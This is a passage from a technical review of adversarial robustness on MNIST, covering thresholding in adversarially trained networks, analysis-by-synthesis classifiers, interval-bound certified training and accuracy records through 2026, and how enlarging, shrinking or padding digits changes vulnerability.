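The trained network passes three copies of the image, thresholded at different levels, to its later layers, which can combine them in this way. The pixels still open to attack are mainly the grey ones along the edges of the strokes. In the example, an attacker can push a pixel of 0.5 up to 0.8, where it counts as ink, or down to 0.2, where it counts as blank.

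The last row may explain why the protection ends so abruptly. Once the budget passes the threshold, an attacker can use all of the roughly 630 blank pixels in a typical digit. Mądry and colleagues measured a sharp drop in accuracy just above 0.3, and suggest that training had tuned the thresholds to that budget. Thresholding works on each pixel separately, however many there are, so it would still work if pixels were replicated, as in b-MNIST.

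Thresholds do not fully explain the robustness, however. The second-layer weights were also sparser than in an ordinary network, and the output layer had large built-in biases toward some digits, possibly because some are riskier to predict under attack. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit.

### Why the protection fails in other norms

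An ℓ2 attacker, unlike an ℓ∞ attacker, can concentrate its budget on a few pixels. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 changes each pixel by about 0.05, which the thresholds erase. The same norm also allows a change of 0.6 in each of six pixels, since √(6 × 0.6²) is about 1.47. In the example above, that is enough to turn a blank pixel into full ink. An ℓ0 attacker has an even easier task, because it can change each pixel in its budget from 0 to 1.

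The thresholds also interfere with gradient-based attacks. Below the threshold, the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker that a larger change to the pixel would affect the output. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD failed to fool their network even at an ℓ2 norm of 4.5, about half the norm of a typical digit. They doubted the result because perturbations of that size can change which digit a person reads.

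Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, confirmed that the network was less robust than earlier PGD measurements had implied. They used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's final label, not its gradients. The median perturbation that fooled the network had an ℓ2 norm of 1.4, whereas the PGD measurements had implied more than 5.

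Schott and colleagues also proposed a different kind of classifier, which they call analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has ten generative models, one per digit, each of which has learned to produce images of its own digit from a short code z. To classify an image x, ABS searches each model for the code whose output best matches x. With G_c(z) for the image that the model of digit c produces, and σ for a fixed noise level, the score of digit c is

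$$s_c(x) = \max_z \Big[ -\frac{\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \text{penalty}(z) \Big]$$

where the penalty is larger for unusual codes. The digit with the highest score wins. The search is slow: for every digit, ABS tries 8,000 random codes and then refines the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

This design is appealing because a small perturbation can change the scores only gradually. Suppose the nearest 3 the models can generate is at an ℓ2 distance of 4 from the image, and the nearest 8 is at a distance of 7. A perturbation of norm 1 can at most change these distances to 5 and 6, so the image is still closer to a 3. Ignoring the penalties, the attacker needs a norm of at least 1.5 to make the two distances equal. Schott and colleagues used this reasoning to derive an average guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.69. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best code, which they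 could check only approximately.

A variant, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on both versions, on Mądry and colleagues' network, and on two convolutional networks without adversarial training. One of the convolutional networks also rounded its input. Each cell below gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation found, followed by the accuracy when perturbations are limited to a fixed size.

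| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ0 (budget 12 pixels) | ℓ2 (budget 1.5) | ℓ∞ (budget 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |

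The adversarially trained network was weaker than an ordinary one against attacks that change only a few pixels. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the digits. Thresholding explains why adversarial training didn't help against these attacks, but not why the network did worse than the ordinary one. Schott and colleagues describe its adversarial perturbations in ℓ2 as no larger than those of undefended networks, but in their own results it had 35% accuracy at a norm of 1.5, compared with 8% for the ordinary network.

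Plain ABS has the opposite weakness. It compares images by ℓ2 distance, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 over 784 pixels allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 8.4, far more than the 2.3 that typically fools it. Rounding raises its ℓ∞ accuracy from 8% to 77% but roughly halves its ℓ2 robustness, about as expected, because rounding can turn a change of 0.5 into a change of 1. The paper reports record robustness in all three norms, but it used two models to achieve this.

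Rounding gave the ordinary network 64% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 without any adversarial training. This is strong evidence that nearly binary pixels account for much of the robustness on MNIST. The 64% is best read as an upper bound, though, because rounding hides gradients even more thoroughly than thresholding does, and the hand-built thresholds that Mądry and colleagues tried gave no protection.

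The choice of budget also affects the ranking. The adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS by 11 points at a budget of 0.3, the value used in its training. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

### Certified training by interval bounds

All these robust accuracies are correct only if the attacks found the worst perturbation for each image. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where an attack failed to do so. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could not make a small network misclassify a particular image of an 8, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

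Certified training avoids the problem by working with a bound on the harm that any perturbation could do. Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues made practical, replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant b, the range has a centre μ and a radius r:

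$$\mu = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad r = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The radius is the same sum as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the largest shift an ℓ∞ attacker can cause.

Take a neuron with two input pixels of 0.6 and 0.4, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −0.2. On the clean image it computes 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. With ε = 0.3, the radius is 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, so the sum must lie between −0.3 and 1.5. ReLU turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, which gives a range from 0 to 1.5. That range is the input to the next layer, where the same two steps follow. (In later layers the inputs have different radii, so each weight multiplies its own.)

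At the output, each digit's logit has a range of possible values. If the correct digit's lowest possible logit is above every other digit's highest possible logit, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label, and the image counts as certified.

The method takes little computation, about as much as running the network twice, but its bounds can be too loose. Suppose the neuron's output h feeds two logits, h + 1 for the correct digit and h for a wrong one. The correct digit always wins by exactly 1. If h lies between 0 and 1.5, the logits range from 1 to 2.5 and from 0 to 1.5. These ranges overlap because the method computes them separately, ignoring that both logits depend on the same h. Gowal and colleagues remove this error by subtracting the two logits before computing the range, but similar errors build up in the earlier layers. Reducing the budget to ε = 0.1 also removes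 the overlap, because h then lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

Training uses the pessimistic values directly. The trainer takes the lowest logit for the correct digit and the highest for all others, computes the loss from them, and adds the ordinary loss on the clean image:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{worst}}$$

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ to 0.5 and raise ε to its target, because training is unstable otherwise. Unlike adversarial training, interval training reduces an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. As the weights adapt, the crude ranges become fairly tight. After training, a slower, more exact verifier usually produces the final count of certified images.

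### Certified accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Wong and Kolter (2017) gave one of the first substantial guarantees for MNIST in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They enclosed every output an attacker could cause in a larger, flat-sided region and used linear programming to bound the worst case over that region. Their convolutional network had a provable error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. A concurrent method, limited to two-layer networks, guaranteed only an error bound of 35%.

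Interval bounds are looser than Wong and Kolter's but gave better results. Using them, Gowal and colleagues cut the best verified error from 3.67% to 2.23% at ε = 0.1, and from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) discusses why tighter bounds often train worse networks. Earlier work attributes this to the loss that tighter bounds produce, which is harder to minimise because it is less smooth and jumps as the weights change.

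Most later methods combine intervals with attacks. One computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example, and another uses intervals in the first part of the network and PGD in the second. Mao and colleagues implemented six certified training methods in one library and tuned them all with equal care. At ε = 0.3 the six were within 0.31 percentage points of each other, and most of the reported advantage of newer methods disappeared. The best reached 98.52% at ε = 0.1 and 93.95% at ε = 0.3.

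Two studies improved these records by a few digits. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a second network to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on perturbed digits while also lowering the interval loss. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) kept the existing methods and searched automatically for better training settings. Their best result at ε = 0.3 came from plain interval training.

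| Source | Year | Certified at ε = 0.1 | Certified at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 2017 | over 94.2% | – |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | 97.77% | 91.95% |
| Mao and colleagues | 2024 | 98.52% | 93.95% |
| Melis and colleagues | 2026 | 98.53% | 93.98% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 2026 | – | 94.00% |

The last three rows are effectively tied. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because repeated training runs vary by about that much. They also warn that researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the test set, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. On CIFAR-10 they found this inflates the results, so the MNIST figures may be slightly too high as well.

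Attacks and proofs together now place a network's robustness within a narrow range. At ε = 0.3, the network of Melis and colleagues kept 94.64% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.98%, the proven minimum, and 94.64%. At ε = 0.1, the gap is only 0.02 percentage points, or two test images.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy remains very large for adversarially trained networks. Mao and colleagues trained one that kept 95.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, higher than any certified network in their comparison. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten digits, even with 1,000 seconds for each. This is only weak evidence that the network is vulnerable, since the verifier ran out of time without finding adversarial examples.

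### Is MNIST solved?

MNIST classifiers have little room to improve at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Melis and colleagues' network labels 99.25% of clean digits correctly and is certified on 98.53%, so an attacker can cause errors on at most another 0.72% of digits. A network certified at 0.3 labels 98.85% of clean digits correctly and is certified on 93.98%, so an attacker can lower its accuracy by at most about five points. Goodfellow and colleagues say people still read the digits easily when each pixel changes by 0.25, which is less than this budget. The certified accuracy at 0.3 is about six points higher than the 88.00% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept in the challenge.

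Progress has also levelled off across quite different methods. SortNet, an architecture whose output cannot change faster than its input, reaches 98.14% and 93.40%. Melis and colleagues call performance on MNIST saturated. Kaulen and colleagues think the field has probably hit a barrier, which they attribute to interval-based training, so it need not be a limit set by the digits. At ε = 0.3, about 600 of the 10,000 test digits still lack a certificate.

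Schott and colleagues set a higher standard, under which MNIST is solved once a model has at least 99% accuracy and the images that fool it look to people as if they could belong to either class. Mądry and colleagues' network does not meet the second condition. The perturbations that fool it are visible but make little sense to a person, and it assigns a digit with over 90% confidence to images that look like noise. ABS does better in both respects, and many of the images that fool it look like something between two digits.

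The certified results do not meet this standard either, because they cover only ℓ∞. A certificate at 0.3 gives some protection in ℓ2, since a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3. But 0.3 is less than a quarter of 1.36, the average ℓ2 norm that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an undefended network. The certificate guarantees nothing in ℓ0, because changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds the 0.3 limit.

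The claim that MNIST is nearly solved is therefore well supported for ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.1, and fairly well supported at 0.3. It does not extend to the other norms, where ABS's accuracies of about 80% show only that the attacks tried failed on that share of images. It also does not extend to images with many intermediate pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is about 40%, at a budget of only 0.03.

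## What happens when the digits are enlarged, shrunk or padded?

Networks with ordinary training become easier to fool when the same digits come in larger images. Five research groups have found this since 2018, using different networks, attacks and ways of adding pixels. The effect largely disappears with adversarial training or a strong enough penalty on large weights. Very small images can also be easy to attack.

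### Enlarging the digits

Shafahi and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each of the original 28 by 28 MNIST digits and two enlarged versions, called b-MNIST, at 56 by 56 and 112 by 112. They changed only the fully connected layer to fit the image size. They attacked each network with 100-step PGD and plotted the share of digits that fooled it against the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. After ordinary training, the networks for larger images were far easier to fool.

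The networks for larger images failed at smaller ℓ2 norms. The difference is larger than the plot shows, because a fixed norm allows less change per pixel on a larger image. Even if all three networks had failed at the same norm, fooling the one for the largest images would have taken only a quarter of the change per pixel needed for the smallest.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues found the same trend in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), using an ℓ∞ attack on fully connected networks. Each network had two hidden layers, which they widened in step with the image, and labelled about 98% of clean digits correctly. The attack took 100 small steps within a budget of 0.1. Because they had rescaled the pixels to unit variance, this is probably only about 0.03 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack was 66.7% at 28 by 28, 53.2% at 56 by 56 and 47.6%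 at 84 by 84, with standard errors below one point.

The same networks did not become more sensitive to random noise as the images got larger, and their accuracy on noisy digits rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.3%. But Galloway and colleagues added the noise before enlarging the images, so it had no detail finer than an original pixel. The test therefore did not cover the patterns an attacker can draw inside each enlarged pixel.

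The study was mainly about batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's activity to a fixed mean and variance over a batch of training images. Adding one such layer barely changed accuracy on clean digits, but accuracy under attack fell to 22.9%, 8.6% and 6.1% at the three sizes. A routine design choice can therefore affect robustness more than a large change in resolution. Adding the layer at 28 by 28 lowered accuracy under attack by 44 points, while tripling the side length without it lowered accuracy by 19.

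### Training that removes the effect

Adversarial training changed the result in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment. The ℓ2 norm needed to fool the network doubled when the images grew from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112, so the change per pixel stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues also prove that the limit for all possible classifiers must double in this way, and they suspect that their trained networks were close to that limit.

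There are two reasons to be careful with this result. A fair comparison requires the training budget to grow with the image, and a network's protection often ends just above the budget used in training. If the experimenters doubled the training budget at each step, that choice caused some of the doubling in the curves. The attack may also have been too weak. PGD had greatly overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network, and the b-MNIST curves may overstate robustness for the same reason.

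Galloway and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler change to training. They added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and tuned its strength for each image size. They first tested it on a linear classifier, using images with sides of 28, 56, 84 and 112 pixels. Without the penalty, the loss under attack grew roughly in proportion to the side length, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had predicted. With it, accuracy under attack on the larger images was 96% to 100% of the accuracy at 28 by 28.

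Galloway and colleagues then used the same penalties in the fully connected networks, without batch normalisation. Accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 by 56 and 84 by 84, compared with 53.2% and 47.6% without the penalty. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points at the smaller size and 1.3 at the larger. The researchers conclude that vulnerability does not inherently depend on input dimension. They tested networks with hidden layers at only two enlarged sizes, but the results show that the decline after ordinary training is avoidable.

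Weight decay also helps explain an older result that seems to conflict with the others. For Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, enlarging the 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels lowered the typical change needed per pixel by only 6%, from 0.164 to 0.155. Their classifier used strong weight decay, and they note that weaker weight decay would have given fewer errors on clean digits. This fits Galloway and colleagues' findings for linear classifiers with and without weight decay.

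### Shrinking the digits

If larger images make a network easier to fool, smaller ones might make it more robust. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) resized the digits to 14 by 14 and 56 by 56 with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. They trained a separate network for each size, based on Mądry and colleagues' architecture but without adversarial training. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a close relative of PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 (about 0.008 to 0.063), which are small for MNIST.

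Without a defence, the 14 by 14 networks were the most robust in all but one comparison. Contrast probably does not explain their advantage. Shrinking a thin stroke mixes ink with blank paper and turns it grey, so the smaller digits had probably lost some contrast, and Pan and Zufelt found that lower contrast makes networks easier to fool. When they halved the contrast of 28 by 28 digits and retrained the networks, accuracy under attack fell by 7 or 8 points at the smallest attack budget.

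Shrinking the digits improves robustness only up to a point. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) also used bilinear interpolation and ordinary training, but with a smaller network of one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. They counted only digits the network had labelled correctly before the attack, so errors on clean digits could not by themselves lower the score. Robustness mostly fell as the images grew, but it was also worse at very small sizes for every attack except Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

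Sun and colleagues attribute the decline at small sizes to overfitting, and note that clean accuracy fell there too. Lost information is another possible cause. Once shrinking has made a 3 look much like an 8, a small change is enough to make a classifier mistake one for the other. Pan and Zufelt likewise found that on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the original 32 by 32 images were more robust than 16 by 16 or 64 by 64 versions. The two MNIST results are compatible if digits remain distinct enough at 14 by 14 and the decline starts at smaller sizes.

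The exception for Carlini and Wagner's attack is hard to interpret because the attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. The share of digits the network still classifies correctly depends on settings such as the number of steps, so it is a poor measure of how large a perturbation the network can withstand.

### When compression favours larger images

Pan and Zufelt also tested two defences that process the image before classification. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and total variance minimisation (TVM) smooths the image while trying to keep its edges. With either defence, larger images were usually more robust at small budgets. On the 14 by 14 digits, TVM lowered accuracy more than the attack had at budgets up to 8/255. A stroke in such a small image may be only a pixel wide, so it is hard to smooth the image without damaging the digit.

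At the largest perturbation budget, 16/255, the advantage of larger digits reversed in some tests. Even with the TVM defense, accuracy on 56 by 56 digits dropped sharply under PGD and a related attack, while accuracy on 14 by 14 digits was much higher.

DeepFool was the exception, as both defences restored accuracy on the 56 by 56 digits to more than 97% whatever the budget. Pan and Zufelt suggest that the reason is the direction in which DeepFool moves the image. A simpler explanation is that DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary that slight smoothing can move it back. This would also explain why a larger budget made no difference, since DeepFool would stop before using the extra.

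These results are weak evidence that larger images are safer. The attacks appear to have targeted the network alone, with compression applied afterwards, but a capable attacker would account for it. Shafahi and colleagues list input compression among the defences that stronger attacks had broken by 2018.

### Adding a border

Padding adds pixels without touching the digit. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, surrounded each digit with a border P pixels wide, all at the mid-grey value of 0.5. The number of pixels is then

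$$d = (28 + 2P)^2$$

A 3-pixel border enlarges the image to 34 by 34, or 1,156 pixels, which is 372 more than the original 784. The paper gives the increase for a border of P pixels as 4P² + 2P, which would be only 42 here, but the correct expression is 4P² + 112P. A 14-pixel border would give 3,136 pixels, as many as b-MNIST has at 56 by 56.

Haldar and colleagues trained a small, undefended convolutional network at each border width, attacked it in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and repeated the experiment 30 times. As the border widened, smaller perturbations were enough to reduce accuracy. The ℓ2 norm needed fell at first and then levelled off. They saw the same pattern under the ℓ∞ attack when they padded Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format.

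The ℓ2 result is more informative than the ℓ∞ result because adding pixels does not increase the total change an ℓ2 budget allows, and any change to the border leaves less for the digit. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the total grows with the number of pixels. For example, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 on the original image and 3.4 with the 3-pixel border. A network that ignored the border would be no easier to fool in either norm, so the networks must have changed in some way that helped the attacker.

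The padding is grey, whereas MNIST's own margin is blank. An attacker can raise or lower the value of a grey pixel but can only raise the value of a blank one, which is already at the minimum of 0. A blank border might therefore have had a weaker effect.

### The results in a common measure

These experiments are easier to compare if each perturbation is measured as a fraction of the distance between two digits of different classes. In ℓ2, that distance doubles when each pixel is copied to double the side length, but stays the same when a border is added. In ℓ∞, it is close to 1 in every case. In the last column of the table, which uses this measure, "falls" means that the attacker needs a smaller fraction of the distance between digits as the images grow.

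| Study | Side length and method | Network and training | Attack | Result as images grow | Relative size needed to fool the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | 28, 56, 112; copied pixels | convolutional, ordinary | ℓ2 | fooled at smaller ℓ2 norms | falls by more than half per doubling |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 28, 56, 112; copied pixels | convolutional, adversarial | ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm needed doubles per doubling | unchanged |
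| Tanay and Griffin | 28, 200; interpolation | linear, strong weight penalty | ℓ2 | norm for 99% error rises from 4.6 to 31 | falls by 6% |
| Galloway and colleagues | 28, 56, 84; enlarged | fully connected, ordinary | ℓ∞ | accuracy 66.7%, 53.2%, 47.6% | falls |
| Galloway and colleagues | 28, 56, 84; enlarged | fully connected, batch normalisation | ℓ∞ | accuracy 22.9%, 8.6%, 6.1% | falls |
| Galloway and colleagues | 56, 84; enlarged | fully connected, weight decay | ℓ∞ | accuracy 87.9% at both sizes | unchanged |
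| Galloway and colleagues | 28, 56, 84, 112; enlarged | linear, weight decay | ℓ∞ | accuracy 96–100% of that at 28 | roughly unchanged |
| Pan and Zufelt | 14, 28, 56; bilinear | convolutional, ordinary | ℓ∞ | usually easier to fool | falls |
| Pan and Zufelt | 14, 28, 56; bilinear | same, with TVM or JPEG | ℓ∞ | usually harder to fool, but sometimes easier at 16/255 | depends on budget |
| Sun and colleagues | range of sizes; bilinear | small convolutional, ordinary | several, including ℓ2 | mostly easier to fool, but very small images also weak | mostly falls |
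| Haldar and colleagues | 28 and up; grey border | convolutional, ordinary | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | fooled by smaller perturbations | falls |

*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) also used several image sizes but cannot show a trend. It studied a classifier that judges a digit by its similarity to stored examples, and proved a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change to turn a confident answer into a confident wrong one. The bound was 3 pixels for telling 3s from 5s at 8 by 8, and between 15 and 76 pixels for telling 0s from 1s at 28 by 28. At 15 by 15, again with 0s and 1s, many pixels also had to change.

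These tests differed in the pair of digits, the number of training images and the rule for choosing pixels. At 28 by 28, changing just the setting that controls how smooth the classifier is moved the bound from 15 pixels to 76. That fivefold range is wider than the 3.5-fold increase in pixels from 15 by 15 to 28 by 28. Smith and colleagues do show that useful guarantees are possible for some two-digit tasks at each of these sizes.

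### Why the results differ

The results differ mostly because the networks were trained differently. In every experiment that used ordinary training, with no defence or weight penalty, enlarging or padding the digits made networks easier to fool, apart from the reversal at very small sizes. The experiments that found little or no change used adversarial training or penalised large weights.

The apparent effect of resizing or padding also depends on the measure used. A raw ℓ2 norm makes enlarged images seem more robust than they are, and MSE makes padded ones seem less robust. With a 3-pixel border, a network that ignored the border would look about a third less robust by MSE.

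The choice of interpolation method seems to matter less when digits are enlarged than when they are shrunk. Enlarging digits by copying pixels and by bilinear averaging led to the same trend, whereas averaging destroys information when digits are shrunk. Nobody has compared the two methods using the same network and attack, so a moderate difference between them could have gone unnoticed.

Architecture could have contributed in the convolutional networks. A filter 5 pixels wide spans five original pixels at 28 by 28, but at most two at 112 by 112. Shafahi and colleagues kept their convolutional layers unchanged, so each filter covered a smaller part of the digit on the larger images. Filter coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because Galloway and colleagues' networks had no filters and showed the same decline. The effect also does not require more weights. Pan and Zufelt's design pooled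 every image to the same size before the fully connected layer, and it was still easier to fool on larger images.

An ℓ2 attack whose steps do not grow with its budget makes the networks for large images look too robust. In the two main b-MNIST results, any such bias would hide part of the decline in robustness after ordinary training, so a better attack could only make that decline steeper. The doubling after adversarial training is less certain, since a weak attack could have produced part of it.

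The decline on enlarged digits is also the better replicated finding, with support from four of the groups. Only Shafahi and colleagues reported the doubling after adversarial training, and only Haldar and colleagues reported the border result for MNIST. Nobody appears to have repeated any of these MNIST experiments since the start of 2025. In the closest recent work, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) compared images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, using datasets other than MNIST.

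## Why do ordinarily trained networks become easier to fool as images grow?

Researchers have traced the decline in robustness to two features of ordinary training. A network starts with random weights, which give an attacker more influence over the output when images are larger. Training then leaves part of those weights uncorrected, because digits hardly vary in many directions of pixel space. For digits enlarged by copying pixels, the two explanations are nearly the same, since the uncorrected part is what remains of the random starting weights.

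### The gradient and the damage an attack can do

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues begin with how much a small perturbation δ can raise the loss L. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change to that pixel. An attacker picks the δ within the budget that makes this sum largest, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \nabla L\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

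Mathematicians call the norm on the right the dual of the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so the rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For an ℓ2 budget, q is 2, so the rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. In the earlier four-pixel example, with gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raised the loss by 0.35. An ℓ2 budget of 0.2 also allows a change of 0.1 to every pixel, but it raises the loss by 0.46 because the attacker can instead put most of the change on the first pixel.

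If a typical gradient entry has size s, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε on an image with d pixels raises the loss by about ε × d × s. Attacks in other ℓp norms scale the same way if their budgets grow as d^(1/p). Doubling the side length quadruples d, so the increase in loss stays constant only if s falls to a quarter of its previous value.

The approximation works well for very small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with various gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, then attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.005. The share of images whose predicted label changed depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, regardless of training method.

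### One neuron with 784 or 3,136 inputs

As images grow, standard initial weights do not shrink fast enough to keep the damage constant. A neuron adds up d products of weights and pixels. To keep its output about the same size for any d, programmers draw the weights at random with a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. Doubling the side length quadruples d and so halves the typical weight, but keeping the damage constant would require quartering it.

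The table shows this calculation for a single neuron connected to every pixel, assuming each weight is exactly 1/√d in size with a random sign. The clean output is the typical size of the neuron's output for a digit with an ℓ2 norm of 9.4. That norm doubles to 18.8 when every pixel becomes a 2 by 2 block.

| | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (d) | 784 | 3,136 |
| Size of a weight (1/√d) | 0.036 | 0.018 |
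| Typical output on a clean digit | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Typical change from random noise of ±0.1 per pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change from an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 (ε√d) | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| ε needed to cancel the clean output | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The neuron's response to clean digits is equally strong at both image sizes, and so is its response to random noise, but the attacker needs to change each pixel only half as much in the larger image.

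Enlarging an image from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 replaces each pixel with a block of four copies. The original pixel has one weight of size 1/28, while each copy has its own random weight of size 1/56. On a clean digit the copies are equal, so the neuron multiplies their shared value by the sum of the four weights. Weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of 2/56, or 1/28, the same as before. But an attacker can change each copy by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. The four changes then add up to ε × 4/56, twice the effect of changing the original pixel by ε.

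This also settles part of the disagreement between Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that vulnerability grows with d, and Tanay and Griffin, who argued that it stays constant. Goodfellow and colleagues did not account for the weights shrinking. Tanay and Griffin's objection holds if all four copies get the same weight, but random initialization gives them different weights.

A raw ℓ2 norm hides the effect, because the weights have a total length of 1 at both sizes.

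### The theorem for untrained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √d growth for deep networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. They add up the contributions of every path from a pixel to a logit. With 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, each pixel has 100 paths to a logit, and each path adds an average of 1/784 × 1/100 to the squared gradient, for a total of 1/784. A wider or deeper network has more paths but correspondingly smaller weights, so the size of the gradient depends only on the number of inputs.

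The theorem assumes that:

- the weights average zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron (the 2 makes up for the signals that ReLU sets to zero);
- weights are uncorrelated within a neuron and independent between layers;
- ReLU switches off half of the neurons regardless of the weights;
- the neurons form layers that no path crosses twice;
- every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks except at the image's edges.

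A freshly initialised network very nearly meets these conditions, but a trained one does not, because training makes the weights depend on one another. The theorem also does not cover networks with residual connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers.

Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, shrinks the gradient because its weights are fixed and smaller than randomly initialised ones. In theory, a convolutional network that reduces each channel to a single value by average pooling alone should be no more vulnerable on large images than on small ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each design and found that average pooling improved robustness with almost the same clean accuracy. The improvement was smaller than predicted because training had made the gradients about ten times larger than at initialisation.

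A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since the loss may level off a short distance away. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proves existence directly for untrained networks with two labels. The input has n positions with c channels each, and the proof looks at what happens when one rotates the channel values. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so it treats all rotations of an input alike. If the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), half of the rotations get each label. When c is large, nearly every rotation lies close to any set containing half of them, so an input with the other label is usually nearby. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/32), there is one within a distance of

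$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{c-2}}\,\|x\|_2$$

A fully connected network is the special case in which every pixel is a channel at a single position. For a probability of 90%, the formula gives a distance of at most 35% of the digit's norm with 784 inputs and 17% with 3,136. In a convolutional network, enlarging a grey-scale digit adds positions but leaves the number of channels, c, at 1, where the theorem does not apply. Daniely's similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth also requires many channels. Neither result therefore shows that convolutional networks become easier to fool at higher resolution.

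### The test on enlarged CIFAR-10 images

To test whether the √d growth survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained one network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, using 13 strengths from zero upward. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of weights. On larger images, the researchers spaced out the pixels that each filter reads so that it always covered the same proportion of the picture. This removed filter coverage as a possible cause of the decline, which the b-MNIST experiment had not done.

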